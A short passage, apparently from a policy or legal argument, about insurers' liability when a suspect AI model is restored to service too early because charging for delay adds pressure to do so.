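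Charging for delay would also add to the pressure on an unprepared insurer to restore a suspect model too early. The law would therefore have to make the insurer equally liable for any harm the model caused after being restored too early.
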